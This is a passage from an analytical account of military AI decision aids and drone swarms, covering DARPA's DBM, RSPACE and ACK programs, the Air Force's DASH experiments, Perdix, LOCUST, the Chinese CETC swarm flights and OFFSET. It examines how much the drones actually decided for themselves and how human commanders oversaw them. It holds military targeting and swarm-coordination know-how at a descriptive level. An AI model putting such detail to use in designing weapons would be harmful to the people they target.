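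If the commander has set a limit of 5 percent on the risk to pilots, only the drones qualify. If the commander has ranked stopping the enemy above everything else, the software proposes the four fighters. If the commander has set numerical weights, the proposal depends on their values. When each percentage point of success adds one point, and each minute of delay and each percentage point of risk subtracts one, the fighters score 90 − 10 − 10 = 70 and the drones score 70 − 2 = 68. If the commander doubles the weight on risk, the fighters fall to 60 and the drones to 66, so the software proposes the drones.

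A bare list with the fighters at the top would hide how close the choice was. If the screen shows the separate figures, the battle manager can see that the order depends on how much weight a pilot's life is given relative to a better chance of success. In DARPA's scenario for DBM, the screen would have shown each option's likelihood of success, risk and effect on the mission, so the battle manager could weigh them without accepting the software's ranking. DARPA and BAE Systems did not describe in their announcements how a commander would set the weights or change them in flight.

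Voshell and colleagues defined "observability" as the ability to see what software is doing and what it is likely to do next, and "directability" as the ability to use that insight to change the software's priorities. They warned that without observability, automation can become "strong and silent". They were also concerned that a person could remain responsible for the team's mistakes while the software had the authority to act. Their paper proposed adding complications to simulated missions to test whether screens gave people enough insight to make good decisions, but it reported no results.

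### Planning without the operations centre

An air operations centre works more slowly than a radar aircraft, planning the next day's flights and adjusting them during the day. Air Force leaders told DARPA that these centres were a single point of failure. The Pacific centre is in Hawaii, far from any likely battle, but an adversary knows where it is and could cut its communications or attack its computers.

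DARPA responded with RSPACE (Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment). It was meant to let smaller staffs at scattered bases share the planning for as many as 1,000 crewed and uncrewed aircraft and long-range missiles. According to AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force*, planners could split the work by region or by function, with one base planning strikes and another planning tankers.

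Each way of dividing the work fails differently. If the base that plans tankers loses contact, strikes planned elsewhere may lack fuel. A region that loses contact can keep operating its own aircraft, but may send them across a boundary into another region's operation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the researchers therefore also studied which staffs should broadcast data and what they should send first if links failed.

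RSPACE had two main tools. Systems and Technology Research, a defence company, wrote software that produced battle plans and orders, with an adjustable degree of autonomy. BAE Systems wrote DIRECT, which took a finished plan and projected where each aircraft should be, how much fuel and how many weapons it should have left, and which enemy defences it might meet. It then compared those projections with live data. If a tanker took off 40 minutes late, for example, DIRECT could warn the duty officer that fighters due to meet it would run short of fuel.

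DARPA said the tools would work from the commander's intent and measure progress towards it. In DIRECT, this seems to have meant checking which of the commander's tasks and objectives the flights had completed, so staff had already turned the intent into a list. Planners could direct the process and were supposed to understand the resulting plan. Lawrence, who ran RSPACE as well as DBM, said airmen never liked the result when they simply pressed an "easy button".

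A duty officer could see fairly easily why DIRECT raised an alert, because the alert pointed to a difference between the plan and what was happening. Explaining why a planning program chose one schedule out of millions is harder, since the reason may be a small saving spread over hundreds of flights.

In January 2021, BAE Systems (2021) announced that the Air Force was adopting DIRECT after less than five years and about $13 million. The company called it the Air Force's future "key mission planning system". That description overstates DIRECT's role in RSPACE, where it assessed and monitored plans produced by another company's software. BAE Systems reported several live demonstrations with operational units but no measurements of how well staffs worked when their communications links were cut.

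Lockheed Martin has published a little more about a similar tool, which began in an Air Force Research Laboratory program. According to *DECS*, control centres bid for strike tasks while keeping the commander's guidance, much as aircraft bid in CBBA. The software tries to keep the plans of disconnected centres similar, so that staff have less to repair when contact returns. In a demonstration, eight to ten centres planned attacks on about 750 aim points in under 15 minutes. That is fast for a plan of that size, but it does not show how much the plans diverged while the centres were out of contact.

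### Bids from every service

Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), another DARPA program, was for commanders who had a target but not the means to deal with it. A "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Traditionally, one service handled most of the steps. ACK's software was meant to assemble kill chains from aircraft, ships, satellites and ground units, regardless of who owned them.

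DARPA's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs* (ACK) describes a marketplace in which commanders are consumers and units that can help them are suppliers. A commander asks for an effect, such as stopping a missile, suppliers offer to provide it, and the commander chooses among the offers. Program staff said that an available unit "raises its hand", according to C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020). DARPA deliberately left route planning for aircraft and missiles out of ACK and gave it to a separate program.

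The hardest part is comparing the value that different services place on keeping their own forces. In CBBA every aircraft uses the same scoring, but an Air Force unit and a Navy ship answer to different commanders with different missions. Suppose the Air Force values keeping its fighters beside a tanker at 80 points and the Navy values keeping its interceptor missiles at 50. The software would assign the missiles, which is the right choice only if both staffs mean the same thing by a point. A staff that wants to keep its aircraft also has a reason to quote a high number. DARPA listed this problem among the program's three main challenges and was still working out what language consumers and suppliers should use for bids and offers.

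Suppliers could also make an offer without revealing how they would carry it out. This protects secret weapons and sensors, and it may make other services more willing to take part. But a commander cannot check why such an offer is good, or whether two offers depend on the same satellite and would fail together.

In September 2020 the Air Force used ACK in a large demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), an air commander faced incoming cruise missiles, and the software analysed thousands of options before recommending which units to use and the best "play". After the commander chose, other software sent orders over a data link to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. DARPA did not report what the commander would have chosen without the software, or how long the decision would have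 taken. It also did not report how the marketplace would work if some suppliers could not be reached.

BAE Systems later won a $6.5 million contract to continue its part of the work. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reports that BAE's software had already updated plans during a live exercise by tracking the status of ongoing tasks.

### Software against human crews

None of these programs published a direct comparison with people doing the same job. The US Air Force began making such comparisons in 2025 through a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April where battle managers and software developers built small software tools for particular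 decisions.

In the second experiment, in August, the teams watched people work without software before designing their tools, according to MeriTalk. The software had to propose ways of carrying out kill chains. It made recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported.

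The Pentagon said that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people. In one case, only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, but officials said one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

That output works out to about 300 options per problem, far more than a crew could use. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take one person two and a half hours, and at 70 percent validity about 90 would be unusable. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of how much the software helps a battle manager, who needs a few good options and a quick way to identify them.

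The Air Force's press release quoted a colonel who said the experiment had "proved" human-machine teaming. At a conference a few days later, an official named Claude (a person, not the AI model) was more cautious, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Anyone would reject a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but a battle manager would have to look up the weather to notice that an infrared sensor had been assigned to a cloudy area.

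In the third experiment, in the autumn of 2025, planners from the United States, Canada and Britain did the same kinds of tasks, including planning air strikes and rerouting aircraft after damage to a base. Six developers supplied the tools. The table gives the results from the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | Software | Human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | under 1 minute | about 19 minutes |
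| Share viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best tools | 48% |

Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) reported this as a general victory for AI. The official figures support that for speed, but on quality they compare the best software with typical human work. If six equally good tools each took a short test, one would probably come out ahead by luck, and its score would overstate how well it would do next time. Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of a gap as wide as 97 to 48. The planners' low score also suggests that the tasks were hard to do by hand in the time available, which is when a decision aid should help most.

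The Test Center said that the software took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and their routes. A battle manager also needs to know how much weight each factor received. After the second experiment, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind DASH, said he wanted the next tools to show commanders the risks and the possible gains and losses of each course of action. Commanders could then reject a tactically valid plan if its possible losses were too high for what it would achieve.

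The speed could matter a lot to a team of drones with an unreliable link. If the commander of the valley search regained contact for two minutes, planners who needed 19 minutes would not finish a new plan in time to send it. Software that needed one minute would leave the commander a minute to check and send its proposal.

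## Perdix, LOCUST and the Chinese fixed-wing swarms

While DARPA and the US Air Force were building planning software for commanders, other organisations were flying large numbers of small drones at once. The best-known examples are the flight of 103 Perdix drones over California in 2016, the US Navy's LOCUST launches, and a Chinese series that reached 119 drones in 2017 and later 200. All of these are called swarms, but the word means only that someone directs many vehicles as a group. How much the drones decided for themselves is hard to tell, because drones that choose their own places look the same on film as drones that follow stored routes.

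### Telling decisions from choreography

A drone light show uses many drones, but they make almost no decisions on board. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese air force expert, explained why in Wei and Ma's (2017) Global Times report, *中国又创新记录!119架无人机“群飞”领先美国*. Quadcopters can hover, so they are easy to position precisely. In theory, planners need only write a route for each one, and the group will fly in formation with no connection between the drones. A larger show requires more routes, but no more decision-making by the drones.

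The Chinese company EHang put on a show with 1,000 drones that could land by themselves if they failed to carry out their instructions. This was a stored response to a fault, which the Predator already had in its emergency mission. Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now* nonetheless treated the show as a sign of military potential.

Four questions help to separate a swarm that makes decisions from one that performs a routine:

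- Does a central computer make the plan? If so, the drones can't adapt once they lose contact with it.
- What do the drones send each other? Positions are enough for avoiding collisions and keeping formation. Dividing up work usually takes messages about decisions too, such as which road a drone is going to search.
- What happens when someone removes a drone or cuts a link? In a formation, the others may simply close the gap. In a team that divides work, another drone should take over the missing one's task.
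- How much did people fix before take-off? They may have stored every route, or only a goal.

The content of a swarm's messages does not reliably show whether the drones are dividing the work themselves. In Lott and Honary's simulations, for example, the DMCHBA robots divided targets without sending any bids. Disabling a drone at a moment the engineers have not prepared for is a better test. If a crew flies the same search twice and disables a different drone each time, drones on stored routes will leave a different strip unsearched on each flight, while drones that divide the work themselves will search the whole area.

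### Perdix at China Lake

MIT students designed the first Perdix, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013. The Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon organisation that looks for new uses for existing technology, sponsored the work. Each drone weighs 290 grams, has a wingspan of 30 centimetres and can fly for a little over 20 minutes. The office dropped Perdix drones from an F-16 fighter in 2014 and flew a swarm of 20 in Alaska in 2015.

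On 25 October 2016, three F/A-18F Super Hornets ejected more than 100 Perdix drones over the Navy's test range at China Lake, according to NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake*. The Department of Defense put the number at 103 and reported that the drones had shown "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". It did not define these terms, but other official statements suggest what they meant.

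Operators directed the swarm by calling plays, such as watching a field, and the drones decided how to carry them out. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, the drones could not change the play, so operators could predict what the swarm would do. CODE used similar play-based tactics. William Roper, who directed the office, gave an example in CBS News' *Preview* of a television report on the test: the drones' mission was "as a team go fly down the road", and they divided it among themselves.

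Stars and Stripes reported, citing Roper, that each Perdix drone used its radio to send the others its position and what it was doing, many times a second. In the 60 Minutes broadcast *Military Drones*, Roper said the aim was to reach a "good enough solution" and get on with the job. CBBA takes a similar approach, but Roper's office did not name the method Perdix used.

The best public evidence that the Perdix drones made decisions together is that they exchanged information about what they were doing and where they were. However, the broadcast illustrated this with eight drones on a computer screen. The film of the 103 drones shows them gathering into a tighter group after ejection, and Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* describes them circling a point. Drones can do both just by reacting to their neighbours' positions.

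The broadcast also described a swarm ordered to patrol three square miles, about 8 square kilometres. If all 103 drones shared that area equally, each would have a square less than 300 metres wide, which it could cross in about ten seconds. With drones this close together, even a poor division of the work would leave few gaps, so good coverage would be weak evidence that the swarm had made good decisions.

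"Self-healing" could mean repairing the formation or reassigning a lost drone's work. If ten drones are each searching a road and one battery fails, the other nine could close up the formation and leave the tenth road unsearched, or one of them could take over that road. The office said only that the swarm had no leader and could "gracefully adapt" to changes in numbers. In a Chinese review, *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpret the term in the weaker sense of formation repair. Officials did not report how many drones they removed during the flight, if any, or how the others responded.

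They also reported no jamming, which matters because, by Roper's account, every Perdix communicated with every other. If each of 103 drones sends ten messages a second, the shared radio channel has to carry more than 1,000 a second. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed Duke University's robotics program, told Smithsonian magazine that bandwidth limited how large a swarm could be in practice. A jammer would lower that limit and could also split the swarm into groups that duplicated each other's work.

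Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* said the drones could presumably keep flying to a preset list of objectives if they lost contact with their controller. That is plausible, but a Predator could do the same. The article also said the drones seemed to choose only where they flew.

The most specific result in the Department of Defense's announcement concerned hardware. The test confirmed that a drone made entirely of commercial components could survive ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. The day after the broadcast, The War Zone complained in *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* that such programs lean towards advertising. The CBS correspondent, David Martin, called the flight "a real test for a real program" in CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*. Both have a point. NAVAIR called the flight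 the program's graduation exercise, and Roper let the cameras in knowing it might fail. But when the broadcast aired, the engineers still had "reams of data" to analyse, and the office published no analysis with its announcement.

Roper's office wanted manufacturers to build 1,000 Perdix drones in 2017 and was working on a seventh design that would probably have "more advanced autonomy". CBS reported that the armed forces could field the drones that year. Seven years later, the review by He and colleagues still listed the October 2016 flight as the latest Perdix test.

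### LOCUST and the Navy's 50 drones

The Navy's Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology program, or LOCUST, began with the problem of launching drones quickly. Its launcher fires them from tubes in rapid succession, so a ship or vehicle needs no runway. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) described two kinds of demonstration, held in several places over about a month. In one, crews tube-launched Coyote drones, which can carry different payloads, and in the other, nine drones synchronised themselves and flew in formation without a pilot. The program planned to launch 30 from a ship in 2016.

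The release attributed the drones' collaboration to "information-sharing" but did not specify what information they shared. It described no task beyond flying in formation and no attempt to remove a drone. A person would always monitor the mission and could take control. The 2015 demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the launcher worked and that nine drones could hold position relative to each other, but they provide little evidence about how the drones made decisions. Lee Mastroianni, the program manager, said nobody had achieved this level of autonomous swarming before.

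Larger swarms were not necessarily more autonomous, even then. Also in 2015, another Navy project flew 50 fixed-wing drones from one ground station. According to Wei and Ma, the drones flew in a leader-follower arrangement and shared information over a radio network. NAVAIR's test engineer for Perdix later described the China Lake swarm as more than three times larger than any known air- or ground-launched event. The engineer either overlooked the 50-drone flight or was counting only drones launched together.

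### China's record flights

The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) disclosed a flight of 67 fixed-wing drones at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, weeks after the Perdix test. In June 2017 it announced a flight of 119. Most public information about both flights comes from the company and state media.

CETC's film from Zhuhai, made with Tsinghua University, also showed drones hunting a missile launcher in a city and diving into it. Popular Science pointed out that this part was computer animation and that the real drones were unarmed.

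In the 2017 flight, the drones launched in quick succession, gathered in the air, split into groups for several targets, surrounded an area in formation and moved as a group. Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, described huge rubber bands flinging them into the air one at a time. CETC's public description doesn't show whether the drones chose which group took which target or followed a list that engineers loaded before take-off.

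Fu thought the flight was more difficult than any light show. A fixed-wing drone must keep moving to stay up, so each one has to know its neighbours' positions and headings and adjust to avoid a collision. To show how unusual the flight was, Wei and Ma pointed out that in March 2017 three drones built in Pakistan under Chinese licence had attracted attention just by flying past a parade in formation.

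Project leader Zhao Yanjie told People's Daily in *电科集团专家详解编队* (2017) that early drones had gone out of control and fallen into valleys and reservoirs. Team members risked their lives to recover the data.

Fu's argument supports the claim that the drones exchanged positions, but it does not show that they exchanged decisions, and Fu did not suggest that they had mastered decision-making. Fu said a practical swarm would also have to judge situations for itself, split around an obstacle and re-form, adjust when drones joined or left, and reorganise when its target or the threat changed. Zhao likewise described making swarms practical and improving their collective intelligence as future work.

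The company later flew 200 drones, according to Yicai Global. This was probably the same flight that the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* dates to November 2017 and says was believed to be the company's largest test. The reports emphasise the record, but flying more drones shows that the launchers and radios could handle them, not what each drone could decide for itself.

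### Inside a 21-drone formation

Researchers at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology published far more about a much smaller swarm. *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes flights of up to 21 drones, each with a wingspan of 1.8 metres, under one commander in a ground vehicle. The commander could plot routes during the flight, monitor the drones and send high-level orders.

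For the largest flight, the researchers divided the drones into three groups of seven, each with two leaders and five followers. Each leader carried a list of waypoints, compared its progress along its route with that of neighbouring leaders, and adjusted its speed to keep pace. The followers kept set positions relative to their leaders, so they did not need the route. Each drone communicated with at most its eight nearest neighbours, so the radio traffic around it did not grow with the size of the swarm.

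The drones also had to solve a small task allocation problem, though only a geometric one. When the formation changed shape, the software assigned the followers new places so that the longest move any of them had to make was as short as possible. Suppose follower B is 10 metres from place 1 and 50 from place 2, while follower C is 40 metres from place 1 and 70 from place 2. Sending B to place 1 and C to place 2 would move the drones 80 metres in total, but C would have to move 70. Swapping them raises the total to 90 metres but cuts the longest move to 50, so the software swaps them. One of the shapes in the experiments was "Ba-Yi", the characters for "eight-one", which stand for 1 August, the Chinese military's founding day.

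The leaders stayed within 10 metres of their routes. When two drones risked colliding, the on-board computer chose a manoeuvre within 50 milliseconds, and the swarm avoided the collision and re-formed within 10 seconds. The drones also planned their way around balloons that the researchers had put in their path. If a drone crashed, the system was designed to choose a new formation for the rest. Wang and colleagues described the control method as reasonably robust to lost messages and failed drones, but their flight measurements cover routes, spacing and collisions and include no trial in which they deliberately cut links.

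Wang and colleagues also wrote that theirs was possibly the first coordinated formation flight, at least in China, of more than 20 fixed-wing drones using distributed control, in which the drones coordinate with one another. CETC had flown 119 fixed-wing drones two years before the paper appeared. Wang and colleagues said that in most earlier studies, each drone followed a route from the ground station and shared nothing with the others. They did not discuss CETC's flights, so they may have thought those drones did the same, or may not have known how they worked. Either way, specialists at a Chinese military university did not treat the 119-drone flight as an established case of distributed control.

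A second paper, *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (2019), extended the work to recognising and tracking targets, again with 21 drones. This is closer to a military task because the drones' flight paths depend on what they find.

### Tubes, trucks and motherships

In September 2020, a CETC research institute tested small attack drones launched from a truck and from helicopters. Tate (2020), in Janes, identified the truck as a Dongfeng armoured vehicle with 48 launch tubes. The evidence is a video that CETC released. According to The Defense Post's *China Unveils Swarm Drone Technology to Overwhelm Enemy’s Defenses*, the video lasted 58 seconds and the test was reportedly meant to check the launch.

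Tangermann noted in *Brutal Chinese Weapon Launches Swarm of Explosive Suicide Drones* that soldiers in the video identified the drones' targets on a tablet. People therefore made the most important decision after launch, and they needed a working link to do it. The drones may have divided the targets among themselves, but the video does not show whether they did.

Other systems are known mainly from state television. In 2020, a China Central Television (CCTV) programme covered a system combining a drone swarm with armoured vehicles, developed by a subsidiary of another state company, CASIC. The programme called a Chinese army unit's training with it successful, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army tests drone swarm and armored vehicle integration* (2020). On 25 March 2026, CCTV's military channel showed Atlas, which consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle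 and a support vehicle. The channel called this the first demonstration of the system's whole process, according to Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026).

A launcher's design can be a clue to how much its drones depend on people. The War Zone's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China’s Big Arms Expo* pointed out the tall mast on another Chinese truck, which extends the line of sight between the truck and its drones. The article argued that without a line-of-sight link, the drones could fly a set route or hit a fixed target, but nobody could give them new targets in flight. This is an outsider's inference, and it assumes that the drones cannot pick targets themselves.

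Small drones cannot travel far by themselves. A Perdix flying at 60 knots for 20 minutes covers about 37 kilometres. Motherships carry small drones closer to the enemy and release them in the air. Janes reported that the Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong had made a "technical verification" flight of a mothership drone that takes off vertically and can deploy smaller drones for reconnaissance or attack.

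Chinese engineers were still working on how to launch swarms in 2025. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, recommended drones of more than 150 kilograms with folding wings and identified gaps between Chinese and foreign systems for launching many drones from a box. Launching from a box or a mothership is not evidence that drones make decisions collectively, because either can carry drones that follow fixed routes as well as drones that bid for tasks.

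### Progress or formation flying?

The table applies the four questions to the flights and to a light show.

| Flight | Who made the plan | What the drones exchanged | Loss of drones or links | Fixed before take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light show | ground planners | nothing | stored response, such as landing | every route |
| Perdix, 2016 | operators chose plays, drones divided the work | positions and activities | officials said the swarm adapted, without results | the plays |
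| LOCUST, 2015 | not published | unspecified information | not published | not published |
| CETC, 2017 | not published | probably positions | not published | not published |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | commander set routes, drones adjusted speed and places | positions and progress | designed to re-form, no published trial with links cut | formation shapes and control rules |
| CETC, 2020 | soldiers chose targets | not published | not published | not published |

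The flights were real progress. Engineers expanded the Perdix swarm from 20 drones to 103 in 13 months, and had to solve problems that may not appear in simulation, such as drones breaking on ejection or crowding the radio channel. Fixed-wing drones cannot stop and wait while their software resolves a conflict, so even a simple formation requires quick reactions on board. A military team also has to stay airborne, reach its working area and avoid collisions before an algorithm such as CBBA can divide its tasks.

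Most of the published results are about launching and formation flying. According to Liang, CETC's own research institute warned in September 2026 that "hundreds of drones flying together" might look impressive without being effective in combat, and listed planning and decision-making among five capabilities to evaluate. Perdix has the best claim to collective decisions, but the evidence is mostly officials' descriptions. Wang and colleagues published measurements, but of drones choosing speeds and places within a formation. No organiser of these flights reported cutting off the operators to see whether the drones could finish a task.

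Roper suggested that Perdix drones could search several roads for fleeing terrorists and decide among themselves how to do it. Eight drones, rather than 100, would be enough for a more convincing test. Someone outside the team would switch one off at random and silence the operators' radio, then see whether the other seven searched its road.

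## OFFSET and Gremlins: DARPA's swarm programs, 2015 to 2021

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program partly provided the test that Perdix lacked. From 2017, its staff filled mock towns with devices that could disable a robot without warning, and two companies sent in swarms of drones and ground vehicles that had to cope with them. Gremlins, a DARPA program that began in 2015, addressed the different problem of carrying drones close to a distant enemy and getting them back. A large aircraft would release the drones in flight and later catch them in the air.

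### Two swarms for one mock town

DARPA wanted infantry units in cities to use swarms of 250 or more robots, as Ethan Steinquest (2021) reported for the US Army in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. It hired two companies, called integrators, to build complete systems. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included researchers from Oregon State University, and Northrop Grumman led the other. DARPA also paid smaller companies and universities to add parts in five short rounds called "sprints". Raytheon's team kept its tactics in the Swarm Tactics Exchange, an open-ended library that included tactics by outside developers.

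DARPA's staff put up printed square codes, much like QR codes, to represent hostile fighters, bombs, clues and other things, so the robots did not have to recognise real enemies. Some codes had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a nearby robot, which then had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it. Robots could also neutralise threats, some of which required several robots at once. The codes let the companies concentrate on using large numbers of robots, but removed most of the difficulty of telling a fighter from a bystander.

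### Building a mission out of tactics

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the layers in which both companies wrote their missions. The lowest layer consists of algorithms, such as one that spots obstacles in a camera image. Primitives use algorithms to make one robot do something, such as move to a point. Tactics combine primitives across several robots, and a mission plan combines tactics.

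In Raytheon's most common tactic, five drones searched the outside of a building. Four covered the walls with forward-facing cameras, and the fifth covered the roof with a downward-facing one. The commander only had to name the building. Each drone then climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own route, flew to the building and descended, often to about 5 metres, to read the codes.

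A plan usually had three phases: search the town for clues, use them to locate an important target, then secure it. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, explain that a tactic could start at the beginning of the mission, when an earlier tactic finished, or on a signal from the commander or the software. Signals let the commander delay a phase until conditions were right.

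Northrop Grumman's operator drew plans on a map, using a different pen stroke for each tactic and lines to link them. By default, a tactic started only if the one before it had succeeded. The operator could insert timers and the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", for example using "not" to start a second search only if the first had failed. One opening plan at the last experiment sent three fixed-wing drones to scan the town, quadcopters to search three areas a minute later, and ground robots north a minute after that. The plan used nine tactics and 14 marks on the map.

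Like CODE's plays, these plans covered only what their writers had foreseen. One of Raytheon's commanders said there was no real way to amend a plan during a mission. When the robots found something unexpected, the commander had to issue new tactics by hand.

### Losing the commander or the other robots

Both swarms relied on a central computer to assign tasks. Raytheon's "dispatcher" chose the nearest free robots with the right equipment. Northrop Grumman's software held an auction in which robots bid according to their battery, health and distance from the task, and a central program picked the winners. CBBA, by contrast, needs no auctioneer. Taranta and colleagues preferred the central auctioneer because the operator could see which robots would take a task, and because it used less radio traffic.

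Raytheon's robots communicated over a private 4G (LTE) phone network. Each needed a clear line of sight to the base station, which relayed even messages between neighbours. A drone that flew behind a building could therefore lose contact with the commander and its neighbours at once. It could presumably still finish its current task, because it planned its own route on board. After finishing a task, drones flew back to the launch area, as they did when their batteries ran low, while ground robots waited in place for new orders. A ground robot that finished its task inside a building, where there was no contact, would not have received them.

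Northrop Grumman used a mesh network, so robots could pass messages around a building. SoarTech, one of the smaller companies, wrote a tactic that left some robots at chosen points indoors as relays. If a robot was silent for seven seconds, the operator's screen marked its state as unknown. Robots also shared information directly with each other about the codes they had read.

The mesh removed the radio base station as a single point of failure, but the central program remained one. Taranta and colleagues acknowledged that if the program failed or could not reach a robot, the operator could no longer command the swarm. They planned to run it on the robots. Another small company, Heron Systems, had already demonstrated an alternative at Fort Benning, with software that spread the auctioneers across the swarm. A robot out of touch with the operator could still receive tasks through other robots.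 This was the closest OFFSET came to a team that divides up work without its commander, but Taranta and colleagues give no figures for how well Heron's software performed.

Neither integrator's robots divided work on board in a way that would pass the test for Perdix. Raytheon's drones could hand over a task when a battery ran low, but the dispatcher chose the replacement. A neutralised drone flew back and landed, and the commander decided what to send next.

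### From New York to Fort Campbell

The table lists the program's experiments. The robot numbers are for the largest real swarms that Adams and colleagues report for Raytheon's team, and the aims are Northrop Grumman's.

| Date | Place | Raytheon's real robots | Northrop Grumman's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | New York City, indoors | not given | try out the robots' software |
| October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | not given | control several robots together |
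| June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | not given | simple reconnaissance |
| December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | 55 drones, 30 ground robots | a large network |
| 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | 50 drones, 60 ground robots | better tactics and controls |
| November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | 139 drones, 44 ground robots | a full-scale swarm |

DARPA cancelled a further experiment because of Covid-19.

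Northrop Grumman's team had to rebuild its network twice. It began with ordinary Wi-Fi, but the concrete buildings created large dead zones. It then bought mesh radios, which its standard messaging software overloaded once there were more than a few tens of robots. The engineers wrote a replacement that sent one message to the whole group instead of a separate copy to each of 200 robots. The new software did not resend lost position reports, because newer ones would soon follow. It numbered commands so that a robot that noticed a gap could ask for the missing message.

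### What flew at Fort Campbell

Raytheon's team planned to bring 250 robots to the final experiment but brought 183, and even those were hard to launch. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain that satellite navigation could misplace a robot by up to 5 metres, so the team tried to keep robots 5 metres apart on a small launch site. A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. In simulations with 60 drones, total blocked time fell as the gaps between drones grew from 2 to 4 metres. Launching in two or three waves often helped too, but more waves sometimes made congestion worse.

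The best-documented mission took place on 16 November 2021, in front of visitors. The team set out 91 real robots and used 74 of them, many more than once. DARPA's devices neutralised a large number within minutes, and within a quarter of an hour most of the drones had returned because they had been neutralised, had finished their tasks or were low on power. A person then walked through the launch site with a Bluetooth device to revive the neutralised ones, while others changed batteries. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated robots. By the end, the commander had used 103 different robots, so the "100" in Adams and colleagues' title includes simulated robots and is a total for the whole mission, not the number in use at once.

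Simulated robots also made the commander's job easier because they could not block real drones or each other. But one commander found that the software would assign real and simulated robots to the same request. When people were working near the real ones, the commander had to pick out simulated drones individually, because a mistake could hurt someone.

The next day, the phone network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and each time it was restarted, the team had to restart every robot. When drones took off in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, some of the older ones fell from the air. The researchers suspected that the wind had tilted them past their limits. The commander's screen was not receiving positions at the time, which delayed the order to bring the rest home. Adams and colleagues do not say how many fell.

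On 18 November both companies flew at the same time, each in its own half of the town. Raytheon's team set out 140 real robots, but its network failed again and the two commanders lost contact with the robots several times.

C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system. None of the missions that Adams and colleagues list matches those numbers. The closest, on 18 November, had two commanders.

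Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots, and one operator ran 174 of them at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. In another run, 100 robots found about 600 codes in the first 20 minutes. But the ground robots could not estimate their positions accurately enough to get through doorways reliably. The team therefore took part mainly in the opening phase of deployment and reconnaissance, and seldom in the assault, which the program was named for.

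Neither team reported deliberate jamming. Buildings, overloaded radios and faulty equipment caused the communication failures. Raytheon designed its system on the assumption that the commander would have a reliable link from close behind the battle. The experiments show how hard it is to keep a large swarm connected even when nobody is attacking the network.

### One commander's workload

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of Raytheon's two commanders, who wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the town as a model they could walk around and enlarge. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and tiredness about every ten minutes.

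About 3 percent of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) showed overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on 17 November, while the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots through software that kept failing. The longest spell on 16 November, when many more robots were in the air, lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

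Sending out a prepared plan took little effort, though the commanders were anxious when they started one. They wore themselves out choosing robots one by one when they could not rely on the software to do it, and working with old information. At one point the positions on the screen were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. This suggests that adding robots adds little to a commander's workload as long as the automation and the network work, and that a poor link quickly removes this advantage.

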